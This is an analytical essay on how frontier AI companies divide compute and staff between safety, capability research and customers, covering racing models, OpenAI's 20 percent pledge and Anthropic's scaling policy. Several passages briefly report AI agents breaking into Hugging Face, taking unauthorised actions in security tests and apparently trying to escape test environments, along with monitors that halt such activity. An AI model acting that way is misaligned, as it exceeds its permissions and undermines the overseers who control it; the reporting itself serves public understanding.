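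It can be rational for a firm to join a race that risks catastrophe, Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk when the number of firms is below a critical number, because the extra resources can go to safety as well as speed, but raises the risk when there are more firms than that.

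In the same model, executives have a reason to ask for regulation of their own industry, because common rules would let every firm slow down without falling behind. UChicago Harris also reports that a firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. Competitors have to believe the commitment, and in the small example above, the firm gains only if it slows down slightly. With two firms, one that committed to a speed effort of 28 percent instead of 33 percent would raise its expected payoff by about 1 percent. If it committed to 10 percent, its rival would slow to 23 percent, but the firm would lose about a fifth of its expected payoff.

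Gan quantifies a similar problem for what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, three companies race, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three followed a common rule on research compute, chosen to maximise their own joint returns, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. If only one company slowed to the pace of that rule, the other two would cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe would then fall to 57 percent, and this drop is about 27 percent of the one under the common rule.

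A minimum safety share also reduces risk less than one might hope if nothing limits speed. In Gan's model, when every company must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, whereas it falls to 4 percent if a common rule also limits speed. But the two shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves no compute for customers. This is possible in the model because it leaves out revenue from customers during the race. A real company would soon run out of money. Real companies might well speed up in response to a safety requirement, but probably by less than this.

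### Proposed amounts

These models explain why a company might spend too little on safety, but they don't give a figure for the right amount. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). That share is well above the 20 percent of its compute that OpenAI had pledged to one safety project the year before.

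A third of the research budget is a smaller share of the company's whole budget, and how much smaller depends on where the money comes from. Suppose compute is the whole budget, and a company puts 50 percent of it into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety is then 9 percent of research. If the company raises that to a third by moving compute from capability research, safety gets about 18 percent of all compute, and capability research shrinks by more than a quarter, to about 37 percent. If it takes the compute from serving customers instead, safety needs 25 percent of all compute, and the share for customers falls by about 44 percent, to 25 percent of the total.

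In a 2025 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Charles Jones asks how much to spend to reduce AI risk. According to Gan, Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. The amount society should spend can be very different from the amount a company should spend, because a company that pays for a discovery that makes every company's models safer gets only part of the benefit. A tax would spread the expense across everyone who buys chips.

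In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed minimum compute shares for both customers and transparent safety research. It would combine them with limits on the models that companies use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk, as Gan describes. The customer minimum would cap capability research, which could use only the compute left over after both minimums are met. This would prevent companies from meeting a safety requirement by taking compute from customers, as they do in Gan's racing model.

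The Institute for Progress proposes a trigger instead of a permanent share. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Until a company crossed a threshold, it could keep its ordinary budget. After that, it would have an incentive to move compute and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making further research safer. The trigger only works if someone outside the company can tell when it has crossed the threshold.

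### Who should give up the compute

In a paper on compute allocation, Gan asks whether compute for extra safety research should be taken from customers or from capability research. Gan models a single company whose regulator decides how to divide its compute. Because the company has no aims of its own in the model, the results concern how much good a larger safety budget would do and don't predict what a company would choose.

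The starting split is the one used above: 50 percent for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage. The speed of learning depends on the safety share *s* as follows:

$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

At the starting safety share of 5 percent, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. It might come, for instance, from watching models the company has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so each extra chip helps less than the one before. Raising the share to 14.8 percent nearly triples safety compute, but the formula gives a learning speed only 1.36 times the original.

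Even so, this has a fairly large effect on the assumed risk. The extra knowledge accumulates over 18 months, and by the end the danger at any moment is about 43 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The chance of a catastrophe over the whole period falls from 75 to 58 percent. In exchange, customers' share of compute drops from 45 to 35.2 percent. Gan values that loss at only 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, because he assumes customers give up their least valuable uses first.

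Whether to take compute for safety from customers or from capability research depends on how harmful delay is. Taking it from capability research, unlike taking it from customers, delays each dangerous level of capability and gives safety researchers more time to prepare. A unit of compute from capability research therefore reduces the danger 25 percent more than a unit from customers. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff period ends.

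If customers could use all of those chips straight away, they would receive 95 percent of compute at the end and would lose a lot by waiting. Gan finds that customers should then give up the compute for safety. If they could never use more than their original 45 percent, they would lose much less by waiting, and capability research should contribute compute. The answer changes at the point where customers can use about 64 percent of compute after the takeoff period.

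| Plan | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Capability research gives up compute, if customers can't use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |
| Customers give up compute early, then get it back | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |

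Customers lose the same amount in total under each of the three plans below the starting split. The last plan does best because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less at the start, when there is less compute and the models are weaker. In this model, spending a larger share on safety early works better than increasing the share gradually as the company's models become dangerous.

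Gan finds that capability research should give up some of its share of compute if it already takes more than 64 percent, regardless of what customers can use later. Anthropic may be above that threshold, in which case, by Gan's test, its extra safety compute should come from capability research. At least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

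All the catastrophe figures rest on assumptions, so the fall from 75 to 58 percent doesn't measure what safety spending achieves. Gan took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project. He chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 percent, a figure also based on that group's judgement. He assumed the starting split and the square root in the learning formula, and the danger in his main scenario ends as soon as the takeoff period does. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower estimates, with medians of 5 to 10 percent according to Gan's paper on racing, although they don't assume a rapid takeoff. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the best-timed plan that takes compute only from customers cuts it to 14 percent.

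Who should pay doesn't depend on the starting risk, but it depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. If that value falls more slowly than Gan assumes, the 64 percent threshold for what customers can use later drops to 43 percent. If it falls faster, the threshold can rise above 100 percent, in which case capability research should always contribute.

Spillover, where safety research also advances capability, is another difficulty. Gan tested what happens when a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. If there is no spillover, the chance of catastrophe with the budget used here is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known in advance. With spillover, the difference can reach 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed compute. The regulator would therefore gain more from learning which safety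 projects also make models more capable than from a better estimate of how productive safety research is.

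## How executives divide computing power and staff

A few senior executives, not a regulator, decide what share of an AI company's compute goes to safety, and they revise the decision often. OpenAI's executives have described parts of this process in interviews, while Anthropic has disclosed less about its own.

### How a team gets chips and people

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described how the company divided its computing power on Matthew Berman's podcast in October 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, decided how to split compute between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research portion. Below them, a small team moved chips between projects. A researcher who suddenly needed more chips went to that team, which looked for projects about to finish.

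Mark Chen, the head of research, explained the ranking on Ashlee Vance's podcast *Core Memory* later that year. Every month or two, he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, ranked about 300 projects by priority. A safety project that needs a year of steady computing power therefore has to keep its priority through six to twelve rankings.

Under a system like this, leaders may seldom refuse a project outright. They move it down the list and give it less compute than the team asked for. Suppose leaders have 100 units of compute for research and fund requests from the top of the list down. The next large model gets 50 units, experiments on training data get 25, and a repair to an existing product gets 15. The last 10 go to an alignment project that asked for 15. If the large model needs 8 more units a month later and the leaders keep the same order, the alignment project is left with 2, even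 though nobody has decided that alignment matters less.

The leaders could prevent this by reserving 10 units for alignment. But the chips may sit idle while the alignment team prepares its next experiment, and managers may come to treat 10 units as a maximum.

Safety teams also compete with each other for computing power. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects in November 2025. A team that has to test a model before next month's launch can point to the launch date when it asks for chips. An interpretability team usually has no such date, so long-term research probably gets a smaller share when chips are short, even if the company's total for safety stays the same.

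Executives can reassign chips faster than people, since a product engineer who joins a security team has to learn the work first. New hires may also become harder to get. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told his staff that the company's technology might soon automate most technical tasks, such as writing and debugging code. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg's reporting, he said that Anthropic might slow its hiring to avoid layoffs later. If AI agents take over more of the work, a safety team that wants more help will increasingly have to ask for chips to run agents on.

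### One pool and no budget line

In its S-1, quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that any part of the pool can replace any other. Anthropic assesses the return on compute in total rather than for each workload.

One such total is revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By this measure, a chip that runs safety or capability experiments adds to the expense and brings in nothing that quarter, but executives can expect the capability experiments to lead to a model they can sell. Safety teams have to justify their chips on other grounds, or show that their work will also help to sell the model.

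An AI company can buy compute a year or more before it knows exactly how it will use it, move the chips as priorities change, and record the expense under research or the cost of serving customers. Such a company may never need a safety budget line. Because nobody has to approve an amount for safety at the start of the year, the company doesn't have to explain at the end why it spent less.

Anthropic calculated safety's share of its AI research compute afterwards, from what its teams had used in a sample week, rather than setting it beforehand in a budget. That gave a figure of about 6 percent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) is much vaguer, saying only that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI.

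The cost of safety work to the company also depends on which pool the compute comes from. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and earned $16.29 billion from them, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. One percent of all its compute cost about $90 million over the same six months. If executives had moved that much compute from paying customers to safety, the accounts would have shown $90 million of safety spending, but the company could have lost up to about $610 million in sales. The actual loss would have been smaller, since a sensible company would turn away its least valuable business first. Taking the compute from capability research would not have reduced sales that quarter, but it might have reduced later sales considerably.

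Chips are not fully interchangeable. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and software written for one kind usually needs some work before it runs well on another. Gan notes a warning in the S-1 that the company may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change. A safety team offered spare chips could still need weeks to make use of them.

### Executives with responsibility for safety

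Frontier developers have also created senior posts and committees for safety. The published duties of these roles mostly concern how dangerous a model is and whether to release it, with little about who gets chips. The table draws on Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a December 2025 OpenAI job advertisement, and Google DeepMind's April 2025 description of its councils. Companies revise these arrangements fairly often.

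| Post or committee | Place in the company | Say over resources | Say over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | A senior executive who must tell the board about serious breaches of the policy | Oversees whether the policy has sufficient resources | Decides together with the chief executive |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises the chief executive | None stated | Recommends |
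| OpenAI: head of preparedness | Part of the Safety Systems organisation | Runs one team | Supplies test results and analysis |
| Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council | Led by a co-founder, Shane Legg | None stated | Recommends safety measures |
| Google DeepMind: Responsibility and Safety Council | The chief operating officer is one of its two chairs | None stated | Reviews projects and advises teams |

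Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the widest formal powers. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. As a founder, he is well placed to win an argument about chips. But he also helps lead the research that competes for them, so he may have to rule on a dispute in which he has an interest.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior safety staff who review test results and recommend safeguards. Altman, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and can do so without waiting for the group. The company's leaders can also reassign the head of preparedness, who leads the work on dangerous capabilities. In July 2024 they moved the first person in that job, Aleksander Madry, to other research.

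In February 2025, safety staff at Anthropic told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for testing. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful", according to Infobae. The staff were able to warn Amodei, but the extra testing time depended on his approval, and he had strong commercial reasons to refuse it.

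Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, told the Associated Press that both a company's internal evaluation teams and the outside evaluators it hires can come under undue pressure.

A company can reduce this dependence on individual executives by agreeing in advance on when work must stop. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the activity pauses automatically if staff can't resolve the alert within that time. Anthropic built a similar system that ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. Rules like these can stop a single task without anyone's permission, but executives still decide whether to postpone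 a whole model.

### Moving staff and chips in 2026

Executives at both companies made large changes during 2026, most of which took effect within weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. It had also given security and safeguard work to researchers who normally do pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

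Nolan reports that the engineers began to move in April, so at least the first transfers were probably not a response to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models took unauthorised actions during security tests.

The 150 engineers equal a little under 3 percent of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September, a figure thezvi takes from the S-1. How many of the 150 did safety work depends on how it is defined, since reliability engineers mainly keep the service running for customers. The loan was also temporary, so staff counts in July and December could differ widely.

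In September 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that, according to Chen, OpenAI had shifted 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. If that is a share of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI had committed to compute for the year, the shift is worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion at an annual rate. If it is a share of research compute, and research still takes about half of the total, the shift is worth half as much. Either amount would be far more than the pay of 150 engineers, who would cost $150 million a year even at $1 million each.

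The percentage describes a change, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI now spends on safety in total. A company that raises safety's share of its compute from 2 to 8 percent has shifted 6 percent, and so has one that raises it from 10 to 16 percent. The dollar value of the shift also depends on how long it lasts. If it lasted only a month, the larger estimate would fall from $5 billion to about $400 million.

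Anthropic announced further changes on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). He presents them as voluntary first steps towards rules he would like to see in law. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January and began to move more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical team leaders, to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

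Most of those earlier transfers to safety work at Anthropic came from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model earns rewards for doing a task well. The reinforcement learning and pre-training teams make models more capable, and the inference team runs them efficiently for users. Moving an engineer from pre-training to alignment helps alignment research but slows pre-training. Such transfers are less disruptive during a delay, when the pre-training team has less to do.

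Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before its staff use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can use it for security, alignment and safety work as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use, so safety researchers will briefly have a better research tool than capability researchers. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic trained such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would mean capability researchers lacked the newest model about 8 percent of the time.

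Some security measures make computing power harder to reallocate. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make the models harder to steal, and it plans to do more of its research in similar environments. Safety researchers will presumably need permission to work there, so a team with enough chips could still have to wait for access to the model it wants to study.

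The November announcement is difficult to reconcile with Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 a month earlier. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic then delayed a model without waiting for its competitors. The S-1 itself contained some evidence that it might do so. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) points out that the filing disclosed an earlier delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns. Still, a six-week delay is small compared with the industry-wide slowdown Amodei has called for, and Mowshowitz may turn out to be right about much longer delays.

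Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses that both companies announced in August. He told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", and he criticised "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The same objection applies to the transfers of staff and chips, because executives who can move 150 engineers to security in a few months can move them back as quickly. But a fixed safety budget agreed in January might have made it harder to respond to a break-in that summer. A company could keep most of that flexibility by setting a minimum safety budget that executives are free to exceed.

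### Putting a price on delay

Delaying a release for safety reasons is also a form of safety spending, and may be the largest. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had held back the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays", though he had no easy way to quantify the cost.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model is delayed by six weeks, it can keep selling its existing models, so it loses only the extra sales the next model would have brought in. Those lost sales come to about $390 million if the model would have raised sales by 5 percent, or about $1.55 billion if it would have raised them by 20 percent.

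Both figures assume that the company catches up as soon as the model arrives. If every later model is also six weeks late, the loss continues. Revenue grew by 45 percent between the second and third quarters. If it kept growing at that rate, and all the growth came from better models, a lasting six-week delay would leave revenue about 16 percent lower at any later date. That is about $2.6 billion in a quarter as large as the third, and the amount would rise as the company grew. The actual loss is probably much smaller, since some of the growth comes from new customers for old models.

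Delaying a training run can also bring in money for a while. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, and the delay may free chips for paying customers. The added revenue depends on whether the chips are suitable for serving customers and whether executives use them for that or for other research.

How far a delay sets a company back also depends on what its rivals do afterwards. Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. If the other US companies delayed their models by the same amount, Anthropic would lose no ground to them.

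The stock market doesn't provide a usable measure of how the delay affected Anthropic's value either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and investors were also reacting to a long essay on regulation and to other events that day. Some may have feared a longer delay.

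Partial pauses are even harder to measure. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. Most training could presumably continue without them, so the company gave up less than several weeks' work. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning might have held up more or less work than Anthropic's longer one, depending on how much of each company's training had to stop.

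Even a correct estimate of the delay's cost would not show how much the delay improved safety, which depends on what people did with the time. If 100 employees spend six weeks on safeguards, they do about 11.5 years of work for one person, which is useful but small beside a billion dollars in lost revenue. The delay may have other benefits that make it more valuable, such as having the safeguards ready before training begins. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. That condition ties the length of the delay to results, though Anthropic itself decides whether its progress is sufficient.

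### Dissolved teams and dismissed researchers

Executives can also dissolve safety teams and reassign their staff. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. That October, it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for very capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company, and his colleagues moved to other teams. OpenAI had created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam in September 2024. The newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team too by February 2026. OpenAI reassigned the team's six or seven members, made Achiam its chief futurist and described the change as routine reorganisation.

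These decisions don't prove that OpenAI cut its safety spending. People who change teams may continue the same research, and a safety researcher who joins a product team may gain influence over the product. The company could also have increased its safety staff in the same months.

But a team also has a leader who can ask for chips and defend a project when executives rank it. After a reorganisation, a researcher from that team may report to a manager whose main task is to ship a product on time. The safety project then has to compete for that manager's support before it reaches the list of 300. Comparing the projects' compute and staff six months before and six months after a reorganisation would give much better evidence of whether it weakened the work than a list of dissolved teams would.

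Dismissals may affect what the remaining staff are willing to say. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said it fired them for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press.

The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. The text of the policies would help settle this, as would knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. A company that trains frontier models has good reason to punish leaks, since some of its information would help thieves or competitors. It could also use the same policies against employees who embarrass it, and the public statements are consistent with either explanation.

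Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss these researchers, others may become more cautious about what they write down or discuss with outsiders. Researchers are among the few people who know how many chips their teams asked for and how many they got.

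## Public promises about safety resources and what became of them

A public promise is one of the few things that might stop executives from later moving chips and staff away from safety. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the problem of controlling future AI systems. That September, Anthropic promised in a published policy to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI later said it was keeping its pledge, but outsiders could not verify this. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026.

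### Five parts of a checkable promise

To check a promise about a safety budget, an outsider needs to know what total the share is taken from, what period it covers, who receives it, what work counts and who checks. If the company described earlier, with 1,000 units of compute, promised 5 percent for safety and used 30 units, it would have kept the promise if the 5 percent meant research compute but broken it if it meant all compute.

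A promise with all five parts could be short. For example, a company might promise to give its alignment team at least 5 percent of its research compute in every quarter of 2027, for experiments on how models behave, and to have an outside auditor publish the figure.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

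| Part of the promise | What OpenAI wrote | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Total | "the compute we've secured to date" | Whether this includes chips on order |
| Period | "over the next four years" | How much compute in which year |
| Recipient | The new team's "effort", but also "many teams" | How much the new team would get |
| What counts | Solving "the problem of superintelligence alignment" | Where this ends and ordinary model training begins |
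| Who checks | Nobody | Everything |

OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that it had been solved, but it offered them no similar way to judge the budget.

Deciding what counts as safety spending is hard, because OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". Such a system would probably be good at other kinds of AI research too, so much of the pledged compute might not qualify under Dean and Larsen's strict rule.

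### What the team received

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised compute, citing about half a dozen people who knew its work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and these people said the team's budget never came close to 20 percent. Between reviews, researchers could request extra chips, known as "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

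Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and the staff revolted until Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. They said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute, and that he had no role in directing the team after the failed dismissal. The team would not have needed an influential advocate if its fifth of the compute had been guaranteed.

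All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a team may well think it deserved more resources. But the sources had good reason to hide their names. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. According to CNN (2024), he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

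This is fairly strong evidence that the team was short of chips, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its pledge, because neither Leike nor Kahn's sources said how much compute the team received. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. Kahn presented the 1 to 2 percent figure as part of a possible schedule, not as a measurement.

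OpenAI told CNN that spreading the team's members across its research groups would help it meet the team's goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the company in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. His numbers are approximate because he no longer worked there. If he was right, OpenAI had lost nearly half of the people best placed to use the compute it had promised.

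### How much compute the pledge required

A fixed amount of compute soon becomes a small share of a fast-growing total. If OpenAI had secured 1 unit of compute for the first year of the pledge, and its compute then doubled every year, it would use 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units over four years.

| Reading of "20 percent" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
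| 20% of each year's compute | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 20% |
| 20% of the first year's amount, every year | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of the first year's amount, spread evenly over four years | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the first year's amount, mostly in the last year | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise requires fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. It also fits OpenAI's wording least well, because a chip ordered in 2025 had not been "secured" in July 2023.

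The pledge came to 0.8 units if OpenAI had secured chips, because it could set aside a fifth of them and use them every year. If it had instead secured a fixed amount of chip time, the pledge came to 0.2 units, because it could use a fifth of that time only once.

According to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, OpenAI's compute spending grew faster than in this example. If compute tripled every year, the four-year total would be 40 units, and the pledge would be either 2 percent or 0.5 percent of that.

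Kahn's sources contradict the readings in the top two rows, at least if the compute was meant for the team, because both require 20 percent in the first year. The sources are consistent with the bottom two. A team with 5 percent of the compute would be on schedule if OpenAI was spreading the 20 percent evenly. OpenAI's research plan also gives some support to a late schedule, since the company intended to use most of the compute after building its automated researcher. But the team would need to know about a late schedule to plan its experiments, and according to Kahn's source, nobody had told the team of one. It seems more likely that OpenAI never made a schedule.

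The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still keep the pledge on its least demanding reading, and its growth has made that much easier than it sounded in 2023. If its 2024 compute bill approximates the value of the compute it had secured, a fifth is about $1.4 billion. The compute that OpenAI reportedly shifted to safety in 2026 would cover that in three to thirteen months, depending on the size of the shift, as long as the work counts as aligning superintelligence.

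### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In a letter dated 22 July, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI could easily avoid giving a number, because the senators asked for one only if the company admitted to breaking its promise. They also left out the words "secured to date", and so described a much larger pledge than OpenAI had made.

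Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would keep honoring the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". His post, reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), also omitted "secured to date". Readers could reasonably have concluded that a fifth of OpenAI's growing compute was going to safety.

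Altman's post also conflicts with Kahn's report on who was supposed to receive the compute. Kahn treated the pledge as a promise to the Superalignment team. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI introduced the team and dedicated the compute "to this effort" in the same sentence. But further down, OpenAI wrote that the compute was for superintelligence alignment and that it expected many teams to contribute. The team therefore had no clear claim to the whole 20 percent.

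The announcement supports Altman's wording even less. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work came in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models and on risks such as misuse and bias. Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" would include that existing work, so OpenAI could have met part of the pledge with compute it was using before it made the promise. The original text is best read as covering all work on aligning superintelligence, whichever team does it, which is narrower than Altman's reading and broader than Kahn's. OpenAI can reasonably argue that other teams' work should count, but it didn't tell the senators how much compute those teams used.

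In September 2026, The Next Web reported another 20 percent figure in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That figure refers to the compute needed for a monitoring system, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had kept its 2023 pledge, though the matching numbers make the two easy to confuse.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready, rather than to set aside a share of its compute for safety. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models were about to reach a new level before the required safeguards were in place.

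This promise was more precise than OpenAI's because it named an event that would trigger the pause and safeguards that would end it. Its weakest point was oversight, since Anthropic tested its own models, judged whether they had reached a threshold, and could rewrite the policy.

The precision did help Anthropic find its own failures. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests in the first year finished three days after the three-month deadline, a delay that would not have broken a promise to test "regularly". It responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed work.

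The promise also had an escape clause, which Anthropic later broadened. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest in making the case for regulation to the US government.

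Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitment to pause. It also separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It had earlier planned to require itself to protect its models from theft by foreign states, but this became an industry recommendation. Anthropic would adopt such stronger measures only if other companies did or if it had a clear lead. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

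### The reasons and the reply

Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Gan's racing model gives this some support, because in the model one company slowing down alone lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than all three slowing down together. But slowing down alone still lowers it, which is a problem for the claim that pausing alone makes the world less safe.

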